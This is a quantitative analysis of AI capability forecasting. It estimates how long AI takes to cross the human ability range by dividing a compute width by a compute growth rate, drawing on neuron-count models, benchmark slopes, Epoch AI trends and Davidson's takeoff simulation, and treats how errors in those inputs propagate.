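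Even a well-tested group's position on the scale can change. Epoch AI notes that new results can shift the values of models whose own scores have not changed, because it fits all the results together. The values for human groups can shift in the same way, so a study that uses a joint model should take both crossing dates from the same version of the fit.

### Parity on tests and parity at work

One reader of the March analysis objected that AI can't have passed average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts, because all of them are still employable. The reader thought the results showed only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, agreed that an expert-level score does not mean AI can replace experts. But she pointed out that real experts took these tests, with limited time, and did worse than the leading models. Expert level therefore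 means matching experts' accuracy on those closed-ended tasks.

That defence supports the crossing dates as facts about tests, but not as estimates of when AI could do the corresponding jobs, which also involve ambiguous instructions, social context and long projects. AI could take more or less time to cross the human range at work than on tests, depending on how much these demands delay it at each skill level. If AI can do an average worker's job two years after it matches average humans on tests, and an expert's job five years after it matches experts on tests, the 29-month crossing on tests becomes a 65-month crossing at work.

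## Indirect estimates of compute width and growth rate

Forecasters can't measure the length of a crossing from its start and end dates if nobody tested it or it hasn't happened yet. They can still estimate the length as W/g, where W is the compute width and g is the growth rate of training compute. They know g much better than W. Most estimates of g for physical compute are between 0.6 and 0.8 OOMs a year, while arguments about W for the human range support values from less than 1 OOM to about 5.

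### Width from neuron counts

One way to estimate W is to treat the neurons in a brain like the parameters of an AI model, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The pseudonymous blogger tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, did this in five steps:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people, with a standard deviation of 10% to 17% of the average. tickybob uses 17%.
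2. Differences in the volume of the skull, a stand-in for neuron count, account for 5% to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. tickybob uses 5%.
3. For neuron count to account for all of the variance, its standard deviation would have to be √(1/0.05) = 4.47 times larger, or 76% of the average.
4. If this "effective neuron count" is normally distributed, the highest value among 10 billion people is about 6.5 standard deviations above the average. That person has 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the effective neurons of the median person.
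5. A language model with six times the parameters needs about 36 times the compute, because it also needs about six times the data to make good use of them.

A factor of 36 is about 1.5 OOMs, which is tickybob's estimate of the distance from the median person to a historic genius.

tickybob calls this a toy model, and says the result isn't sensitive to the 5% in the second step. But with 15% instead, W falls to 1.2 OOMs, and with a standard deviation of 10% in the first step as well, it falls to 0.9. The published figure is therefore the widest that the stated inputs allow. The fifth step matters even more, since it doubles W. A person with six times the neurons doesn't live through six times as much experience. If compute rises only in proportion to neurons, W is 0.8 OOMs.

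Commenters objected to the normal distribution in the fourth step. niplav pointed out that if the factors behind intelligence multiply, so that a severe weakness in one greatly lowers overall ability, ability would follow a log-normal distribution, which has a much longer upper tail. tickybob replied that intelligence test scores look close to normal. Mo Putera answered that this is weak evidence, because test publishers rescale the raw scores to a standard curve. As niplav acknowledged, the genetic evidence gives tickybob some support, because many genes with small, additive effects would produce a normal distribution.

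The choice of distribution changes the answer more than any of the inputs. A log-normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation puts the top person at about 80 times the median, and W at 3.8 OOMs. The normal distribution also can't be used to estimate a width that starts from a weak performer, because a standard deviation of 76% of the mean would give about 9% of people fewer than zero effective neurons.

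The link between neurons and intelligence is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* knows of no study that has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. Another commenter on tickybob's post argued that the connections between neurons, which genes and experience shape, probably matter more than their number; a language model, after all, is the same size before and after training.

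### Width from standard deviations gained per OOM

AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked from the other direction in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He estimated how many standard deviations (SDs) of human ability AI gains from each tenfold increase in effective compute. Dividing the gap between two human levels by that rate gives W. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, which gives these widths:

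| Evidence | SDs gained per OOM | W for a gap of 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 1 | 5 OOMs |
| AlphaGo Zero's progress during training | 2 to 4 | 2.5 to 1.25 OOMs |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 2.5 to 0.8 OOMs |

The exam figure comes from comparing how the two models ranked among human candidates. GPT-4 was better by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, a US college admission test, and by 1.9 on a calculus exam, with an average of 1.2 over five exams. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, so the average gain is 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. Any single exam would be a poor guide, because estimates of W from the SAT or the calculus exam alone range from 2.6 to 15 OOMs.

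OpenAI's reasoning models seem to confirm the figure of 1 SD per OOM, but only for reinforcement learning compute, which is part of the total. From o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3, scores in programming and mathematics contests rose by about 1 SD each time, and Greenblatt thinks each step took roughly ten times the reinforcement learning compute. If reinforcement learning were 10% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase in it would raise the total by only 0.28 OOMs, and the same results would imply 3.6 SDs per OOM of total compute.

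AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, rose from about 2400 to 4000 Elo between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Greenblatt counts this as about 1.9 SDs for a little under three times the compute, or roughly 4 SDs per OOM. He warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and that a later version with a larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. The program searches through possible moves as it plays, and he thinks the gain without that search might be closer to 1 SD per OOM.

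The brain-size figure is based on the finding that people whose brains are 1 SD (about 12%) larger have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 steps of 12%, which gives 6 SDs per OOM if compute is proportional to brain size. If a larger brain also needs proportionally more data, as a language model does, the figure is 3. This figure and tickybob's estimate both depend on the same weak correlation between brain size and test scores, so they don't independently support each other. Factors other than brain size may also contribute to the correlation, such as ageing, which shrinks the brain and lowers IQ in other ways too.

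Greenblatt gives more weight to the evidence from AI, and his best guess is about 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars". That makes W about 4.2 OOMs for a gap of 5 SDs. He assumes that some of the extra compute goes into running more and faster copies of the AI, so W would be smaller if all of it went into ability.

The gap of 5 SDs is uncertain too. It depends on the size of the profession, since the best of 10,000 people is only 3.7 SDs above the median. It is also measured in SDs of ability within one profession, which may differ from the SDs among everyone who takes the exam. If ability varies half as much within the profession as among exam candidates, the gap is only 2.5 exam SDs, and at 1 SD per OOM, W is 2.5 OOMs instead of 5.

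Greenblatt suspects that counting in SDs makes progress look too fast near the top of the range. His alternative is that each OOM improves AI's rank among professionals by a factor of 20. Going from 1,000th to first in a field of two million would then take 2.3 OOMs, compared with 1.3 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM. This choice therefore especially affects estimates for a crossing that ends at the best human rather than at a good professional.

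### Width from AI test scores

Analysts can also read W from the scores of models whose training compute they know. W is then the difference between two points on a logarithmic scale:

W = log₁₀(compute at the upper level) − log₁₀(compute at the lower level)

An error in either human level therefore becomes an error in W. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. The two expert baselines for that test are 11.5 points apart, so the choice between them changes W by nearly 1 OOM, about two-thirds of the width in tickybob's model. Models that used less than 10²⁴ operations mostly score near chance, so the test can't locate the lower end.

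MATH has human scores at both ends of the range, 40% for a doctoral student and 90% for an olympiad medallist. Epoch AI finds that AI scores on MATH's hardest level rise by about 17 points per OOM, though with more scatter, which would put W at 50/17 = 2.9 OOMs. This estimate is rough because the human scores cover problems of every difficulty. Each human score also comes from only one person, and if a different doctoral student had scored 57%, W would be one OOM smaller.

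Task length gives another estimate of compute width. The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute figures and finds that ten times the compute goes with tasks about five times as long, or 3.2 times as long using only four GPT models. Going from 5-minute to 3-hour tasks, a factor of 36, would take 2.2 OOMs of compute at the first rate and 3.1 at the second. Task length tracked release dates more closely than it tracked compute, probably in part because algorithms were also improving.

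These methods also require a figure for the compute each model used. When developers don't disclose it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 OOMs. With an independent error of that size at each end, the error in W would be about 0.48 OOMs. Using these estimates to find how much compute separates two scores is also largely circular, because the result will mostly reproduce the curve that Epoch AI used to make the estimates.

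### Estimates of the growth rate

The latest edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, says that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Its figure for AI models in general since 2010 is slightly lower, at 4.4 times. An earlier study by Epoch AI, with data to May 2024, shows how the answer depends on the models and period:

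| Models and period | Growth per year (90% interval) | g in OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) | 0.61 (0.57 to 0.66) |
| Notable models since February 2022 | 4.4 times (1.5 to 11.8) | 0.64 (0.18 to 1.07) |
| Ten largest models at each date, since 2010 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) | 0.72 (0.69 to 0.76) |
| Ten largest models at each date, since 2018 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.69) |
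| Ten largest language models at each date, since mid-2020 | 5.0 times (3.1 to 7.3) | 0.70 (0.49 to 0.86) |

The intervals reflect scatter in the data, but not the choice of data. For the ten largest models, the intervals since 2010 and since 2018 barely touch. The estimate since 2018 excludes two versions of AlphaGo that used unusually large amounts of compute. Including them lowers estimated growth from 4.2x to 3.3x (0.52 OOMs) per year.

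Taking the logarithm makes most of these differences smaller. Growth of 6 times a year is 50% more than growth of 4 times, but in OOMs the two rates are 0.78 and 0.60, a difference of about 30%. For small errors, the rule is:

relative error in g ≈ relative error in the growth factor / ln(growth factor)

The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.6, so a 10% error in fivefold growth becomes an error of about 6% in g. When growth is below about 2.7 times a year, the logarithm is less than 1, and the relative error in g is larger than the relative error in the growth factor. The interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, a nearly eightfold range, still leaves a sixfold range in g.

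### Undisclosed compute in recent models

Secrecy makes the recent growth rate much less certain than the long-run one. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI compiled a list of 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It rated only nine of its compute estimates as high-precision and gave no figure for eight models. Those eight included OpenAI's o1 and o3, because reasoning models can score well with less training compute than such scores used to require. For Claude Opus 4, it guessed a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a factor of four.

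The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released that model in July 2025. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would be more than eight times larger by November 2026, but the list has no newer run to confirm this. The fivefold figure is therefore closer to an extrapolation than a measurement for closed 2026 models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

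An error in estimated compute distorts g less over a longer period. Suppose an analyst overestimates the newest model's compute by a factor of five, or 0.70 OOMs. Then g is 0.12 OOMs a year too high if the comparison is with a model from six years earlier, but 0.70 too high, making it twice its likely value, if the comparison is with a model from one year earlier.

Spending gives a rough check on the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also finds that AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of about 6 times a year at Anthropic (0.78 OOMs) and 4.5 times at OpenAI (0.65 OOMs). Both are consistent with the long-run trend, but the spending also covers running models for customers,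 so training compute may have grown more slowly or more quickly.

The trend may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that by about 2027 they will reach nine months, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth would fall to 3.6-fold, or 0.55 OOMs a year, unless developers added chips faster. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly still, at 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 OOMs.

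The strongest model also may not come from the largest training run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. If a smaller model reaches the upper human level first, the growth of the largest runs is a poor guide to the date.

### Matching the units of width and growth

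Greenblatt's widths are in effective compute, so converting them to years requires the growth rate of effective compute, which he estimates at about 15-fold, or 1.2 OOMs, a year. At that rate, a width of 5 OOMs takes 4.2 years to cross. Dividing it by the growth of physical compute alone, 0.70 OOMs a year, gives 7.1 years, about 70% too long. The percentage error is the same for any width.

The mistake can be larger when the width also includes gains made after pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts growth in physical compute at 4.5 times a year, or 0.65 OOMs. Better algorithms multiply that by about 3. Improvements such as tool use and better prompting multiply it by about 3 again, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these give growth of about 40-fold a year, or 1.6 OOMs. Dividing a width that includes all these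 gains by 0.65 instead of 1.6 would make the estimated crossing time about 2.5 times too long.

It isn't always obvious whether a width is in physical or effective compute. A width that holds the algorithm fixed, such as tickybob's, should be paired with growth in effective compute. A width based on the physical compute of successive frontier models should be paired with growth in physical compute, because better algorithms have already reduced the compute the later models needed.

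For example, if ten times the physical compute goes with tasks five times as long, and physical compute grows by 0.70 OOMs a year, task length should double every 7.4 months. METR's doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, or 6.4 months. Using 1.2 OOMs a year instead would count the better algorithms twice and give 4.3 months. METR's more recent doubling time of about four months doesn't support that calculation, because it comes mostly from later models than those in the task-length post.

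The slope of 12 points per OOM on GPQA Diamond is harder to classify. The data include both older and newer models, and the newer ones score higher with the same compute, so the slope reflects some algorithmic progress but not necessarily all of it. The right growth rate for a width based on this slope is between 0.70 and 1.2 OOMs a year.

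## How errors in width and growth spread the crossing time

The calculated crossing time is a width divided by a growth rate. Nobody knows either input exactly, so the result is a range of years. The size of that range depends on how large the two errors are and whether they tend to occur together.

### Combining the two errors

It is simplest to express both errors as factors. An analyst whose best guess for W is 2 OOMs may think the true value could be half or twice that, so anywhere from 1 to 4. Taking logarithms turns the division T = W/g into a subtraction:

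ln T = ln W − ln g

W counts powers of ten, so a factor-of-two error in W means an error of far more than a factor of two in compute.

The spread of ln T then follows from the standard rule for the variance of a difference:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln W) + Var(ln g) − 2 Cov(ln W, ln g)

Cov, the covariance, measures how much the two errors move together, and it is zero if they are independent. Its term has a minus sign because overestimating W makes T too long and overestimating g makes T too short, so the two errors offset each other when an analyst overestimates both.

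If the errors in ln W and ln g follow a joint normal distribution, ln T is normal too, and T itself has a log-normal distribution. This assumption suits a width that comes from multiplying or dividing uncertain numbers, such as a gap in human ability divided by the ability AI gains per OOM, because each of those numbers may be off by some factor. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, follows from a 90% interval, which spans 3.29 standard deviations of a normal distribution:

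σ = ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.29

### A worked example

The values for W and g in this table are illustrative. The row for T assumes that their errors are independent.

| Quantity | Median | 90% interval | σ | Variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.0 OOMs | 1 to 4 | 0.421 | 0.1776 |
| g | 0.70 OOMs a year | 0.5 to 0.98 | 0.205 | 0.0418 |
| T | 2.9 years | 1.3 to 6.2 | 0.468 | 0.2194 |

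The median of T is 2 divided by 0.7. The 90% interval extends a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.468), or 2.16, below and above the median.

W accounts for 0.1776 of the total variance of 0.2194, or 81%. Knowing the exact growth rate would narrow the interval for T only slightly, to between 1.4 and 5.7 years, while knowing the exact width would narrow it to between 2.0 and 4.0 years. Epoch AI gives a narrower interval for g for language models than the one in this example, with growth of 4 to 6 times a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs. With that interval, W would account for 97% of the variance, and better records of compute growth would hardly narrow the interval for T.

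The distribution is skewed because the same factor covers more years above the median than below it. Multiplying 2.9 years by 2.16 adds 3.3 years, while dividing by 2.16 removes only 1.5. The long crossings pull the mean above the median:

mean of T = median × e^(σ²/2) = 2.86 × 1.116 ≈ 3.2 years

The median is the time by which the crossing is as likely as not to have finished. The mean is the better figure for someone who expects costs to rise in proportion to the length of the crossing.

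If the errors in width and growth are independent, pairing their extremes gives a range for T that is too wide for a 90% interval. The narrowest width with the fastest growth gives 1/0.98 = 1.0 years, and the widest with the slowest gives 4/0.5 = 8.0 years. W is above 4 and g is below 0.5 at the same time in only one case in 400, and the range from 1.0 to 8.0 years contains T with a probability of about 97%.

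*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a blog post that forecasts when AI could do all economically useful work, includes two extreme scenarios. The aggressive scenario combines fast growth in compute and algorithms with a high estimate of what AI could already do in 2024, and the conservative scenario combines slow growth with a low estimate. They give dates of 2026 and 2035, compared with a central forecast of 2027–28. The post rightly calls the scenarios "very aggressive" and "very conservative", and treating them as a 90% interval would overstate the uncertainty in growth and 2024 capability.

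### When the errors are correlated

Errors in W and g are often not independent. Their correlation leaves the median of T at 2.9 years but changes the spread:

| Correlation between ln W and ln g | 90% interval for T | Mean of T |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 to 8.0 years | 3.5 years |
| −0.5 | 1.2 to 7.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 1.3 to 6.2 years | 3.2 years |
| +0.5 | 1.6 to 5.2 years | 3.1 years |
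| +1 | 2.0 to 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

The first row matches the paired extremes. Pairing is therefore correct only if a wide range always comes with slow growth.

Errors in the width W and the growth rate g are positively correlated when one mistake raises both, as an error in estimating algorithmic progress can. Suppose AI crossed a range while physical compute grew by 2 OOMs at 0.70 OOMs a year, and an analyst converts both figures into effective compute. If better algorithms add 0.30 OOMs a year, W is 2.86 OOMs and g is 1.00 OOMs a year. If they add 0.50, W is 3.43 and g is 1.20. The crossing takes 2.9 years either way, so the error cancels. Other errors in W, such as a misplaced human level, do not cancel, so the overall correlation is less than 1.

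A negative correlation arises when a wide range also means slower growth. This can happen simply because a long crossing lasts into a period when compute grows more slowly. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* argues that training compute can keep its current pace only until around 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. If compute grows by 0.70 OOMs a year for three years and by 0.20 after that, the three widths in the worked example give these times:

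| Width | Time at constant growth | Time with the slowdown | Average growth rate during the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 0.70 |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 0.70 |
| 4 OOMs | 5.7 years | 12.5 years | 0.32 |

The slowdown doesn't affect the median, because a crossing of 2 OOMs ends just before the slowdown begins. But it more than doubles the upper limit, so an analyst who used 0.70 for every width would underestimate that limit.

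### When division only returns the dates

If W and g come from the same dated models, dividing one by the other adds no information. Suppose a model from January 2023, trained with 10²⁵ operations, reaches the lower human level, and one from January 2026, trained with 10²⁷, reaches the upper level. The width is 2 OOMs. Compute grew by 2 OOMs in three years, or 0.67 a year, and 2/0.67 is three years, which is just the interval between the two dates. In symbols, with C for compute and t for date:

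W / g = (log C₂ − log C₁) / [(log C₂ − log C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)] = t₂ − t₁

The compute figures cancel. If the later model had used a fifth as much compute, W would be 1.3, g would be 0.43 and T would still be three years. So the agreement between the two methods doesn't test the compute estimates. It doesn't test the human levels or release dates either, because both methods use the same ones.

Many cases are only partly circular. Suppose the true width W is 2 OOMs, the true growth rate g is 0.70 OOMs a year, and the analyst overestimates the later model's compute by a factor of five. W rises to 2.70. If g comes from other models, the crossing time T rises from 2.9 years to 3.9. If g comes from comparing the same model with one from six years earlier, the mistake also raises g to 0.82, so T is 3.3 years. If g comes from the two models that define the crossing, T doesn't change.

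An independent check needs a width from another source, such as brain sizes, or a growth rate from models not used to measure the width. Dividing the width by a growth rate from another period is also useful, because it gives a forecast that the original dates alone can't. For example, AI might have needed 2 OOMs of compute growth to cross the human range at one skill, and an analyst might expect a similar skill to have the same width. If compute now grows by only 0.55 OOMs a year, the next crossing should take 3.6 years.

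### Where the log-normal assumption fails

A log-normal width is always greater than zero, but a measured width can be zero or negative. When analysts get W by subtracting the compute at one human level from the compute at the other, the errors at the two ends add to W or subtract from it instead of multiplying it. If the error is normal and equal to the 0.48 OOMs found earlier for models of undisclosed compute, the true width is almost certainly positive when the best estimate is 2 OOMs. When the best estimate is 0.5 OOMs, there is a 15% chance that the true width is zero or negative, meaning that AI needed no more compute to reach the supposed upper level than the lower one. This happened in ImageNet, where the best untrained volunteer beat one of the practised annotators, so AI passed those two levels in the wrong order.

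In such a case it is better to simulate the two endpoints and report how often their order reverses. Discarding the negative widths would make the crossing look longer, because the remaining widths average 0.63 OOMs instead of 0.5.

Growth close to zero causes a worse problem, because T rises without limit as g approaches zero. Epoch AI estimated growth for notable models since February 2022 at 0.64 OOMs a year, with an interval of 0.18 to 1.07. For a fixed width of 2 OOMs, the central value gives a T of 3.1 years, the fast limit 1.9 and the slow limit 11. The slow limit is further from the central value than the fast limit is, even when compared as ratios, so a log-normal distribution for g centred on 0.64 would make the upper tail of T too short.

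A normal distribution for g has the opposite fault. It gives some probability to growth rates arbitrarily close to zero, so T has no finite mean, even if most of the distribution is near 0.70. Percentiles still exist, so the median and a 90% interval remain usable.

A possible halt in growth is easier to handle as a separate case. Suppose there is a 90% chance that compute keeps growing by 0.70 OOMs a year and a 10% chance that it slows to 0.10. Crossing a width of 2 OOMs takes 2.9 years in the first case and 20 in the second. The median is still 2.9 years, but the mean is 4.6, and the unlikely case accounts for nearly half of it. If growth stopped in that case, the mean would not exist, and it would be sensible to report "2.9 years, with a 10% chance that growth in compute never completes the crossing".

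### Davidson's simulation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy contains the best-known published estimate that divides a distance by a speed. His distance is the increase in effective compute between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, which he puts at 4 orders of magnitude, plausibly 1 to 8. This isn't the human range at any one skill, because much of the distance comes from differences between tasks. AI that does 20% of tasks may be superhuman at some and hopeless at others.

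Davidson's estimate from simple division was 8 years. Accounting for investment more carefully raised it to about 12, and adding AI's own contribution to research and economic growth cut it to about 5. He illustrates the effect of that contribution with a toy calculation in which x is the fraction of tasks still to automate, and progress runs at a constant speed of 1 without AI's help and at a speed of 1/x with it. Going from x = 0.8 to zero takes 0.8 units of time without AI's help and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 with it, which is 2.5 times faster. In his full simulation, g therefore rises during the crossing, so T is no longer a fixed W divided by a fixed g.

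To get a distribution, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the results of the 10,000 draws. For most inputs, half the draws fell between Davidson's cautious value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive value. He also rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. These are the resulting crossing times:

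| Version | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Simulation with lower compute requirements for full automation | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Davidson's own adjusted view | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

Crossing times in the main simulation roughly follow a log-normal distribution. Their 10th percentile is a factor of 3.6 below the median, and their 90th is a factor of 4.3 above. A log-normal distribution with the same median and the same ratio between those percentiles would have a mean of 5.2 years, and the *Monte Carlo analysis* page of the project's website gives 5.1. The fit is worse in the far tail, where the 99th percentile is 28 years in the simulation but would be 35 in the log-normal. One likely reason is that Davidson never drew inputs outside his chosen limits. Another is that the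 crossing times cover only the 89% of runs in which full automation arrives before 2100, and the missing runs probably include many of the slowest crossings.

The gap alone can't explain such a wide spread in the crossing time. If the gap ranged from 1 to 8 OOMs, its 90th percentile would be about 5 times its 10th before any rejections, while the crossing time's 90th percentile is 16 times its 10th. The rest of the spread comes from the speed of progress and its link to the gap.

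Davidson gives reasons to expect a negative correlation between the gap's width and growth. If full automation needs less compute, the gap is smaller and growth is faster. The gap is smaller because it can't exceed the distance from today's largest training runs to full automation. Growth is faster because a single training run would still use a small share of the world's chips, and developers could quickly increase that share. In his simple calculation, a gap of 2 OOMs takes 2 to 3 years to cross and a gap of 4 OOMs takes 8, so doubling the gap roughly triples the time. He thought he had overestimated the correlations in the simulation, which would make its extreme results too common.

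The last row of the table includes factors that the simulation leaves out. Davidson made very short crossings more likely because AI's abilities might jump, and otherwise lengthened the times by about 30% to account for delays in building and using AI. The median barely changed, but the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 16 to 67. These judgments account for more than a third of the spread on a logarithmic scale, so a 90% interval taken directly from a simulation can be much too narrow. Davidson described his probabilities as "still massively in flux".

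Using later evidence, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts growth in effective compute at about 12 times a year, compared with 2.5 times in the original interactive model. In OOMs, that is 1.08 a year instead of 0.40. At constant growth, a gap of 4 OOMs would take 3.7 years instead of 10. This is a change by a factor of 2.7, larger than the factor of 2 uncertainty in W in the worked example. Growth in effective compute is much harder to measure than growth in physical compute, mainly because it includes algorithmic progress. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, although most measurements in specific fields suggested one to two years. If g, like W, is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, each contributes half the variance.

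### How well the evidence supports the gap

The full *Takeoff speeds report* lists the evidence behind the 4 OOMs and weights each kind from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks may need training on much longer episodes than others | More than 5 | 2 |
| AI needs different amounts of compute in different fields | About 5, at least 3 | 4 |
| AI improves with compute within one field | About 5, at least 4 | 3 |
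| Animals with larger brains are more capable | About 3 | 2 |
| People with larger brains score higher on IQ tests | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Automating part of a job is difficult, so partial automation may come only shortly before full automation | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The compute needed for full automation also sets an upper limit on the gap, and the weaknesses of existing AI limit how early the gap can start, but neither constraint has its own numerical estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* calls considerations of this kind "hand-wavy".

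In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objected more specifically that the range within one field reveals little about the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks, because AI has passed the whole human range in some fields and barely entered it in others. The reviewer rated this objection as highly severe. The range in Go could be too wide for the purpose, since only the best players can earn a living from the game. The reviewer also objected to averaging lower bounds. If one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, the combined lower bound is 5 rather than the average of 3.5.

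The five rows with numbers have a weighted average of 4.2 OOMs if "more than 5" is counted as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5. The largest lower bound is more than 5 OOMs. At Davidson's average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year without help from AI, the crossing would take about 8 years using the weighted average and more than 10 using the largest lower bound.

The *Takeoff speeds report* answers part of the objection. It estimates that an intermediate amateur at Go is about 2,800 Elo points below the best player, and that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to AlphaGo's rating. Crossing that range would take 4 to 9 doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 OOMs, and starting just below professional level would halve the range. Davidson says such figures underestimate the gap between tasks, so he raised his estimate for that row to 5 OOMs. He therefore averaged adjusted guesses, not raw lower bounds.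 He also had a reason not to use the largest guess, since the difficulty of partial automation suggests a smaller gap. But the Go figures don't show how large the adjustment should be, so the reviewer's main point stands.

For the human range at a single skill, the objection applies to the 4 OOMs instead, and the range in Go is the right kind of evidence. At 0.5 OOMs of effective compute a year, crossing a width of 1 to 3 OOMs would take 2 to 6 years.

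The reviewer also questioned whether Davidson could simply add the growth rates of software and physical compute to get the speed. In a published comparison of two kinds of neural network, the advantage of the newer kind grew with compute. Each OOM of compute spent on it was worth 1.18 OOMs spent on the older kind. If future algorithms bring similar gains, simple addition makes g too low and T too long. The reviewer saw reasons for both a wider gap and faster progress, and expected the outcome to differ substantially from the forecast.

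Davidson's simulation also omits the lag between developing AI and using it. He partly allowed for this by counting only tasks that organisations could hand over to AI within a year, which makes the gap smaller. The reviewer doubted that a smaller gap can always represent a delay. One reason for doubt is that shrinking the gap shortens a crossing in proportion to its length. Cutting the gap from 4 OOMs to 3.5 shortens an 8-year crossing by a year, but a 2-year crossing by only three months. A lag that is a year shorter at the upper end than at the lower end would shorten both crossings by a year.

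### Errors in months and errors in proportion

Like that lag, errors in release dates have a size in months that doesn't depend on how long the crossing takes, whereas errors in W and g stretch or shrink the estimated crossing time in proportion. Which kind matters more therefore depends on the length of the crossing and on how the analyst measured it.

In the worked example, W/g approximates the time between two training runs. Anyone who wants the time between two public releases has to add the change in release lag, which earlier had a standard deviation of 4.2 months. The errors in width and growth already give T a standard deviation of 19 months. If the two kinds of error are independent, the total is:

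√(19² + 4.2²) ≈ 19.5 months

The 90% interval changes from between 1.3 and 6.2 years to between 1.2 and 6.2. The date error is too small to matter much here, but it would matter for a shorter crossing with the same proportional uncertainty:

| Median crossing time | Standard deviation from width and growth | Share of total variance from the date error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 months | 62% |
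| 1 year | 6.6 months | 29% |
| 2.9 years | 19 months | 5% |
| 10 years | 66 months | 0.4% |

The two kinds of error are equal when the median is about 8 months.

A crossing time calculated by subtracting two observed dates contains no error from the width W or the growth rate g. If the dates are one year apart, a date error of 4.2 months gives a 90% interval of about 5 to 19 months. Finding out when the two models finished training would narrow this interval, but estimating W or g more precisely would not.

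When both methods can be used for the same crossing and their errors are independent, the most precise combination weights each result by the inverse of its variance. For a crossing of about three years, with an error of 4.2 months from the dates and 19 months from the calculation, W/g would get less than 5% of the weight. Calculating a crossing time from compute is therefore most useful when one of the dates is missing or still in the future.
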